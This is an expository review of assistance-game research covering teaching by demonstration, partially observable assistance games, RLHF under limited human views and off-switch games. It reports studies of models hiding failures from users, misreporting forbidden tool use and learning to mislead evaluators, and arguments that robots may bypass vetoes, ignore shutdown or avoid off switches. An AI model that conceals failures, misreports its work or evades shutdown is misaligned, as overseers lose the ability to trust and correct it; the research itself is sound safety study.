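There is good evidence that people teach other people by demonstration. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group only collected points. The other group knew that another person would watch their route before crossing a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. These teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes walked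 in loops over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. A standard IRL algorithm also learned the rewards better from the teachers' routes, even though it does not model the demonstrator as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan used these routes to test a literal and a pragmatic robot. As their theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot guessed the reward function significantly less accurately from the literal group's routes than the literal robot did from the teachers' routes. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot on the teachers' routes, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

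One reason may be that some people in the teaching group did not really teach. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

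A model that predicted the teachers' actions better did not help the robot infer the reward function. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. In a version of their example about drinks, a person reached for the teapot twice and a mug once when she wanted tea. When she wanted coffee, she reached for a mug twice and the grinder four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly, while the other wrongly predicts that she reaches for a mug two-thirds of the time when she wants coffee.

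The observed actions are four times as likely under the first model as under the second. But when she reaches for a mug, the first model gives tea and coffee equal probability, while the second gives coffee a probability of 2/3, which matches the data. The second model does better only because its error cancels out an error in the robot's prior, which treats the two drinks as equally likely although she wanted coffee twice as often. The example therefore shows that a human model and a prior need testing together, not that accurate human models are undesirable.

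Taking people literally also causes problems when they choose their signals with the listener in mind. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) reports that simulated language learners struggled with a pragmatic speaker unless they modelled the speaker's reasoning.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block game with b = 0.2, the literal robot earns a respectable average of 1.6 because most people want the L, but anyone who wants the wide shape can never get it. With the pragmatic robot, a person can get either shape if she knows which action to take, and if she gets the wrong one, she could do better next time by changing her action.

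Milli and Dragan compare results for people whose behaviour is fixed, while the reply is about what people could achieve if they adapted. The reply is convincing for a robot that someone uses every day, if she can see its mistakes and they are not serious. For a single interaction, or one where a mistake would be serious, average performance with people as they currently behave matters more. Neither paper tests whether people learn to signal to a pragmatic robot.

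### Training the human

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them assume that people are good teachers. One can also train people to teach. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices demonstrate how to grasp and lift blocks. Half practised with a headset that showed a path to follow, how to hold the gripper and how fast to move. The others practised the same amount without these cues. Everyone then gave 30 demonstrations per task without help, and a robot arm learned to imitate them.

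Robots that learned from the trained group had a success rate 63 percentage points higher on the block tasks. Two months later, with no further training, the advantage was still 39 points on average with unfamiliar fruits. Each group had ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is large.

The cues taught people to be consistent. In simulation, demonstrations that varied in path, grip or timing lowered the robot's success rate by 70 points on average, even though every demonstration completed the task. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study did almost the opposite when they took detours to show which tiles were safe. Detours help a learner that infers rewards, but this robot copied movements. To teach well, a well-meaning person therefore also needs to know how the robot learns.

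### Learning a code over many rounds

People and robots can also work out a code by trial and error, as in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who measure success by assistance regret. Over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward the players earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most if someone had known every θ in advance. With α = 1, the players must match that pair. The 63% guarantee corresponds to the easier benchmark α = 1 − 1/e. Regret against this easier benchmark grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4) and takes 16 times as many rounds to halve. If the players share a code from the start, total regret grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

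A shared code lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, and the robot can switch to it directly. Otherwise, the robot has to relearn what her actions mean whenever she changes her policy.

The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share uses maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Suppose the human has buttons that only send signals, and the robot can cook many dishes, each of which satisfies some of her possible cravings. The robot can assign only one dish to each button, so finding the best policy pair means choosing the dishes that together satisfy the most cravings. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

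The difficulty is that she has fewer buttons than cravings. If she had a separate button for each craving, the robot could learn the best dish for each button. The block game is easy because she has two actions for two shapes.

Her preferences can change from round to round, but the guarantee also requires that they not depend on what she and the robot did in earlier rounds. Suppose she has ten possible preferences but only nine signals, and the players earn 1 whenever the robot identifies the right preference. An opponent who chose each preference after studying the previous rounds could keep the players' expected reward at or below 0.5 per round. In hindsight, some fixed policy pair would have earned at least 0.9 per round, and 63% of that is 0.57, so the guarantee would fail.

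## A human who sees only part of the world

Someone who asks a software assistant to install a program usually reads a short report at the end instead of watching every step. CIRL cannot describe this situation because it assumes that both players see the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and ask whether a robot that shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to hide information from her. They find three such reasons, and in each case the robot hides information because doing so increases her reward.

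### Separate observations

A partially observable assistance game, or POAG, adds three things to CIRL: a set ΩH of observations for the human, a set ΩR for the robot, and an observation function

O(oH, oR | s′, aH, aR),

the probability that she observes oH and the robot observes oR when their actions have led to state s′. The function covers both observations jointly because they may be related, for example when both players hear the same crash. It also depends on aR, so the robot can influence what she sees. She still knows θ from the start and the robot does not. Each player's policy now depends on its own past observations and actions.

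A POAG is a two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard. The shortcut for CIRL relied on θ being the only private information, but in a POAG the robot may also have seen things that the human has not. The human then doesn't know what the robot believes, and the robot doesn't know what she thinks it believes. Each policy has to specify an action for every private history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

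Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove the hardness result with a tiling puzzle. Each of two players sees one randomly chosen position on a large grid and names a tile to put there. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions. A player who saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit. Since neither player knows the other's position, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The game lasts just long enough to spell out the two positions in binary, so the size of the grid can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

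NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the players could share everything they see, the game would become a POMDP. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and therefore probably easier. Emmons and colleagues see this as a reason to let the players communicate.

### What makes a signal less informative

Suppose a human is judging whether a cup is cracked. Whether or not it is, she is right with probability 0.9 under a bright lamp and 0.74 under a dim one. Anyone who had her bright-lamp judgement could randomly reverse it 20% of the time to imitate her dim-lamp judgement, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This requires no knowledge of the cup, because the reversal rate is the same for cracked and intact cups. No such procedure can turn the dim-lamp judgement into the bright-lamp one.

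Adding noise in this way is called garbling. In general, a signal P̂ is at most as informative as a signal P if there is a random function F such that, in every state s,

if X is drawn from P(· | s), then F(X) has the distribution P̂(· | s).

David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that when one signal is a garbling of another, a rational person deciding alone does at least as well with the original, whatever the decision is about. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way because neither can be produced from the other. For example, one signal might show only whether the cup is cracked, and another only whether it is full.

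Emmons and colleagues call a robot's action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the human a more informative signal, whatever she does. Choosing a dim lamp over a bright one is interference if both cost the same to run, but not if the bright lamp drains a battery that she cares about.

An optimal robot often gives the human more information instead of interfering with what she sees. Suppose it has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, on a computer that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the robot switches logging on first, she runs the experiment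 only after a success, and the average outcome rises from 0 to 0.5. The optimal robot therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

More generally, if the human sees everything the robot sees, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. The proof uses garbling. If an optimal pair included interference, the robot could give the human the better signal instead, and she could add the noise herself and act as before.

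### Hiding what will not work

The result changes when the robot knows something the human does not. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, she asks for a list of available CUDA versions. There are ten versions, and only some of the available ones are compatible with her other software. She can see which versions are available, and the robot can see which are compatible. The robot cannot talk to her, but it can remove versions from the list. She then installs one version and receives a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

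The robot should remove every incompatible version. The human can then pick any version left on the list and is certain to gain 1. She doesn't need to know that the robot is filtering the list, because she will choose correctly even if she assumes it is complete. The paper assumes that all combinations of available and compatible versions are equally likely, provided that at least one version is both. Under that assumption, she would choose correctly only 53% of the time if the robot showed her the full list.

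This seems to conflict with Blackwell's theorem, since removing an entry destroys information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If the human knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. They prove that every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the robot does not interfere at this policy level. At this level even inaction can be interference, as when a robot that knows a door is locked withholds that information by not trying the handle in front of her.

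A human who doesn't know about the filtering installs the right version but may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. If she later needs one of them for another computer, this mistake could waste her time. The example does not count this lost time because the game ends after one installation.

If the robot can send her unlimited messages, it no longer needs to interfere here, because it can leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that she may misunderstand them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that limited communication can also make a robot less willing to let the human switch it off.

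### Offering a choice that does not exist

The robot may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers in a cluster, both built for ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by Intel and the other by AMD. She gains 1 if she gets the brand she prefers. Later, the robot will choose either a CPU machine or one built for graphics processors (GPUs) for her, and she gains 10 if it picks the type she prefers. The robot initially considers every combination of preferences equally likely.

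If she sees the true options, she picks her favourite brand and gains 1. Her choice doesn't reveal whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, so the robot has to guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the robot instead makes one of the two machines look like a GPU machine, her choice does reveal this preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the robot then chooses correctly, for a total of 10.5.

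She and the robot could earn just as much with an honest display if they had agreed on a code, such as "the first machine means GPU". But she would then have to ignore her immediate preference between the two machines in front of her, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that every optimal pair in this game involves either such a code or interference. The interference also occurs at the level of the whole policy, and letting the robot send her messages does not remove the need for it. If they can communicate in both directions, so that she can state her preferences, every POAG has an optimal pair in which she acts on her immediate preferences and the robot does not interfere.

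The robot could ask her instead. Emmons and colleagues point out that a robot with many decisions to make would have to ask very often, but one question about processor types would be enough here. In practice, the example is a better argument for asking good questions than for showing false options.

### A summary instead of the manual

The third reason arises when the human makes mistakes, even if neither player has private information. Suppose she has to run a command with one of two options. The wrong option is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The robot can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is right. The summary is a garbling of the manual. With the summary, she expects the right option to be worth 4.

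If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she chooses as follows:

| What she reads | Value she expects from the right option | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual therefore yields (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary. Its drawback is that she sometimes learns from it that little is at stake, and then makes many more mistakes.

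The advantage depends on β, and the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that a similar reversal holds generally. Boltzmann-rational people who are sufficiently erratic never do better with less information, while sufficiently rational ones do better without information that only shows how much better the best action is.

They motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their model leaves out reading difficulty. The manual does worse only because the Boltzmann formula ties mistakes to the size of the stakes. A real person may well be careless when the stakes are small, but only data can show whether her carelessness follows the formula closely enough to justify hiding the stakes from her for a predicted gain of less than 2%.

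### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding has both a benefit and a drawback. The human chooses one of five products. Each is worth H + R, where H and R are random numbers between 0 and 1. She can see H, and the robot can see R for some of the products. The robot hides a fixed number of products, and she chooses among the rest with probability proportional to exp(βH). The robot's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest R, counting an unknown R as 0.5.

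For a human who chooses completely at random and one who always picks the highest visible H, the average value of the chosen product follows directly from these rules:

| Products hidden | Random human, robot sees R for 2 | Rational human, robot sees R for none | Rational human, robot sees R for 2 | Rational human, robot sees R for all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
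| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations ran 30,000 trials per setting, with β from 0.01 to 100, and showed the same pattern. If the human is very erratic, the robot should hide all but one product and so make the choice for her, even if it knows less than she does. If she is more rational, it should hide fewer, because hiding products also keeps her from using some of her knowledge of H. A robot with no private information should hide nothing. No people took part, and the simulated human infers nothing from a product being hidden.

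### Knowing the robot's policy

Emmons and colleagues call the robot's behavior interference rather than deception because it makes the human less certain but still lets her form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. To form them, she needs to know the game and the robot's policy. She can then treat the robot as part of the environment and compute the probability of each state from her observations, as in any POMDP. If the robot changes its policy between games, she also needs to know its starting policy and its learning rule. A calibrated prior over its possible policies is also enough.

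Real users rarely meet these conditions. A neural network's policy is encoded in billions of numbers, and even its developers cannot read it off as a rule. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a human who knows the exact policy "unrealistic". The calibrated prior is a weaker requirement, since the human only has to be right on average about how often such robots hide things. But she would need experience with cases in which she later found out what had happened, and she tends not to find out about hidden failures.

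### Training on what people can see

The robots in these examples maximise the human's true reward. Lang and colleagues study robots that learn from the judgements of people who see only part of what happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs or action sequences. A program infers a reward function from their choices, usually with a Boltzmann model, and the language model learns to maximise that reward function.

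The standard method assumes that people see everything they judge. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the human sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the true sequence of states s, and compares sequences by the value she expects under that belief. If each sequence always produces the same observations, RLHF trains the robot to maximise J_obs, the average value its behaviour appears to have, rather than J, the true average.

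Suppose a robot can suppress error messages during an installation that works half the time. A success is worth 2 to the human, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because it takes longer to track down. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or a skipped installation. If she considers a hidden failure 20% likely, she values an empty log at −0.4. Showing errors is worth 0.5 on average, and she values it correctly. Hiding them is worth 0 on average but appears to her to be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so RLHF trains the robot to hide them. If she considered a hidden failure more than 50% likely, the robot would learn to show errors instead. The trained robot never skips the installation, so every empty log now means a hidden failure, and her belief is wrong.

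Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The robot makes her overestimate its results more than the best policy would, so it looks better than that policy. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the robot gives up real value to stop her from underestimating its results. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no message, a robot with a sceptical user may learn to print a long log that she would rather not read.

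They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF leads to a policy that is worse than the best one, provided that the best policy does not also maximise Jobs. The argument is short. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the robot's results and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

Jobs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

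A designer who knew the human's beliefs could correct for them, but sometimes only partly. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the human whether or not the robot was suppressing errors. So no amount of her feedback can show whether she values these two cases differently. In four small simulated tests, a method that was given the human's beliefs found the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

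People also don't have beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea and describes standard RLHF as the special case in which the designer assumes people's beliefs about these features are correct.

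### Language models that hide failures

Experiments support the central prediction that training can improve appearances without improving results. They also suggest that limited time can have the same effect as a limited view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) usually gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

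Hidden actions can have an even larger effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, rewarded them only for task success, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that returned the correct answers. The models used the tool in less than 1% of cases before training and at least 99.7% afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also presented the result as an ordinary web search. But in a role-playing task where deception was already common, it became less frequent after training in two of the three models.

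Ordinary users also encounter agents that conceal failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, where the user sees only a final report. They count a case as deception if the report suggests success but the agent's actions did not achieve it. This definition resembles deceptive inflation but does not require the agent to gain from concealing the failure. When the agents could not open a file, the share of answers that did not mention this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. The study did not vary how the models were trained, so it cannot show that feedback from people with a limited view caused the behaviour.

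Better reporting rules can considerably reduce how often agents falsely claim success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's request and a failed tool call, and collected 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. In the first three models tested, the false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user forced a choice or asked the agent to conceal the failure.

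In POAG terms, the required format gives the human a more informative signal, although the agent still writes the evidence field itself. Every task in the study involved a failed tool, so it is unknown whether the format would make agents understate their results when the tools work.

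## A robot that can be switched off

A person benefits most from knowing what a robot is about to do when she can still stop it. But a robot that maximises a fixed reward usually has a reason to keep her from stopping it, because it collects no more reward once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* whether this reason disappears when the robot is unsure what its reward is. Their model is an assistance game with a single decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the model fits any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a human, so the switch need not be a physical button.

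### What waiting is worth

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once without her consent, which earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. This earns U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.

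A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting earns max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and stopping on the basis of the average, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot would otherwise have acted, Δ is the expected harm that her veto prevents. If it would otherwise have stopped, Δ is the expected benefit of the actions she approves.

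Suppose the action's utility U is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she stops the action whenever U is negative.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability p, waiting earns 2.4(1 − p) − 2p = 2.4 − 4.4p, which exceeds 0.4 when p is below about 0.45. At p = 0.5 her answer is independent of U, and waiting earns only 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting for a human who presses the switch with a fixed probability regardless of U, because waiting then amounts to choosing at random between acting and stopping.

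The gain also vanishes when the robot is certain of U. If it knows that U is 4, acting and waiting for a rational human both yield 4, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the human errs with probability p, waiting yields 4(1 − p), so any chance of a mistake makes acting better.

### How reliable she has to be

The tolerable error rate can be far lower than 45% if the robot is more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, waiting yields 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

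At an error rate of 2%, there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel if she refuses it. Booking it loses only 5 on average if she doesn't want it, but gains 45 if she refused by mistake, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after she has said no. Neth concludes that a robot can want to hear her answer without being willing to follow it, because it loses nothing by listening to an answer it can ignore.

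The value of waiting depends heavily on the kind of mistakes she makes. A Boltzmann-rational human errs mainly when little is at stake. In the hotel example with β = 1, her mistakes would lower the value of waiting by only about 0.02, so the assistant should still ask. Neth considers other errors, such as a misheard answer or a user's self-deception about what she wants, which need not become rarer as the stakes rise.

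Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to U. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, so the car should not give the child an off switch.

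A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the robot also has to work out which action to propose.

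### Deleting files

So far the human has known everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the partially observable off-switch game. In their main example, the File Deletion Game, a human asks a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot has obtained code that is either legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows only the version, the robot knows only the type of code, and they cannot talk. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

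| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, she can only go by the version when she decides. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. If it waited with legacy code, she would block the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Running legacy code without asking earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where her veto prevents a crash. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Her veto is still useful,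 since a robot that never waited would average only 1/2.

If she could also see the type of code, the robot could always wait, she would always decide correctly, and the average would be 2. If instead the robot could also see the version, it could get the same average without ever waiting. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the robot's observations add nothing to hers, some optimal policy pair has the robot always wait, and when hers add nothing to the robot's, some optimal pair has it never wait. The better-informed player can therefore make the decision alone, even without knowing the whole state. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the human knows U.

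### Better informed, consulted less

It would be natural to expect a robot to wait more often for a better-informed human. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on the other two. If the robot has type A code, running it at once earns (1 − 2 + 3) / 3 = 2/3, while waiting earns 3/3 = 1. Waiting is also best with type B, so the robot always waits and the average is 1.

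Suppose she can now see the full version number. She still refuses to run version 1.0, but she agrees to run version 1.1 because the code is then worth 0.5 on average. That decision is right for type B code but wrong for type A. Waiting with type A code now yields only (0 − 2 + 3) / 3 = 1/3, so the robot should run it without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, although the robot consults her less.

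She could also infer from the robot's question that the code must be type B. But the robot's best policy is the same if she doesn't, so the effect does not require a sophisticated user.

Letting the robot send messages can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the robot's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the robot can report everything it observes, at least one optimal pair of human and robot policies has the robot always wait.

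In these games, the robot bypasses the human only when doing so raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff function may leave out part of what she wants. A veto could protect those missing preferences, but the robot gives that protection no weight when deciding whether to bypass her.

### Obedience to an imperfect human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) argues that complete obedience is also undesirable. In its model, the human gives an order at every step, and the robot learns her reward parameter θ from her orders but may disobey them. The paper proves that a robot that acts on the mean of its belief about θ gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the first robot learns more, it comes to follow her orders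 only when they are optimal. A less rational human eventually gains more from the robot's disobedience, but the robot also learns θ more slowly from her orders.

This result requires the robot to consider the right set of possible rewards. In simulations where the reward was a weighted sum of features of each action, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still outperformed the fully obedient one. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

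Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, for a robot that uses no prior and chooses the θ that makes the human's orders most probable. With the right features, such a robot should agree with almost any first order, because some θ makes nearly every order sensible. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks what share of the orders it would have agreed with if each had been the first. If the share is too low, it keeps obeying. The test made the robot with missing features more valuable and did no harm when the features were complete.

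### A reversed sign

The test cannot catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the human orders the good action, the robot counts this as a correct prediction, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action forever.

Carey's main example is a programming error in the reward function. A robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have reversed a sign, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then chooses the risky plan whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other cases can add at most 1.9, because no outcome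 is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch partway through the risky plan doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. If the code forces the robot to obey a shutdown command, she can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the switch.

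Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down and achieves nothing. A more careful scheme, utility indifference, sets the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would expect to receive by continuing once it has reached the switch. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance by freeing the switch's parts for another use.

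The proofs by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remain valid, but they assume that the robot updates its belief correctly from a correct prior and reward function. Carey points out that people most need an off switch when such assumptions fail. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if its prior or reward function is wrong.

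### More rounds and costly answers

The original game ends after one decision, so the robot loses no later opportunities by shutting down. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad. Its best policy is then to ignore the command, skip the round and propose the other action next. The problem disappears if the human has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on, because she then has no reason to order a shutdown while a good action remains.

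Her answers also take time and effort. If each answer lowers the payoff by c, the gain from waiting in the first example falls from 2 to 2 − c, and the hotel assistant should stop asking once c exceeds 0.5. Breaking a long plan into small steps makes each step easier for her to judge correctly but requires more answers. Freedman and Gleave note that few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree. In their examples, robots that ignore a shutdown command typically pause or look for an alternative, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan.

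A robot with no uncertainty will not defer to a human if deferring carries any penalty, however small. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves this even for a perfectly rational human. In the paper's model, the robot learns what the human wants from her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to her. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, and rough approximations of the distribution led to much the same decisions as more accurate ones. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building such systems from models that give no measure of their uncertainty.

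### When the robot has learned enough

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then act on its own judgment. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference therefore depends on what other information is available to the robot as well as on the robot's calibration.

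In the first example, a single hint can end the robot's deference. If she errs 10% of the time, the robot should wait for her verdict only while its belief that U is 4 is below about 0.92. That belief starts at 0.6. An earlier hint in favour of the action, as reliable as her verdict, would raise it to 0.93, and the robot would then act without asking.

*Updated deference* develops this into a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because the human knows something about its goal that it does not. But it could do even better by learning what she knows and then pursuing the goal itself. A robot that foresees this already has a reason to avoid shutdown, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

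This may be harmless if the robot learns the right goal. It is dangerous if the robot's prior leads it to the wrong goal even after it has seen all the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. If it is unsure only about the colour, objections to the paperclips themselves cannot change its plan.

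Keeping the robot uncertain is difficult. If human behaviour reveals little about the goal, humans are poor at pursuing it, and the robot has less reason to leave the decision to them. If no observation could settle the goal, the robot will average over the remaining possibilities and treat the result as a fixed goal. *Updated deference* concedes that a prior that reliably led to the right goal would remove the difficulty, but that finding one would largely solve the alignment problem itself.

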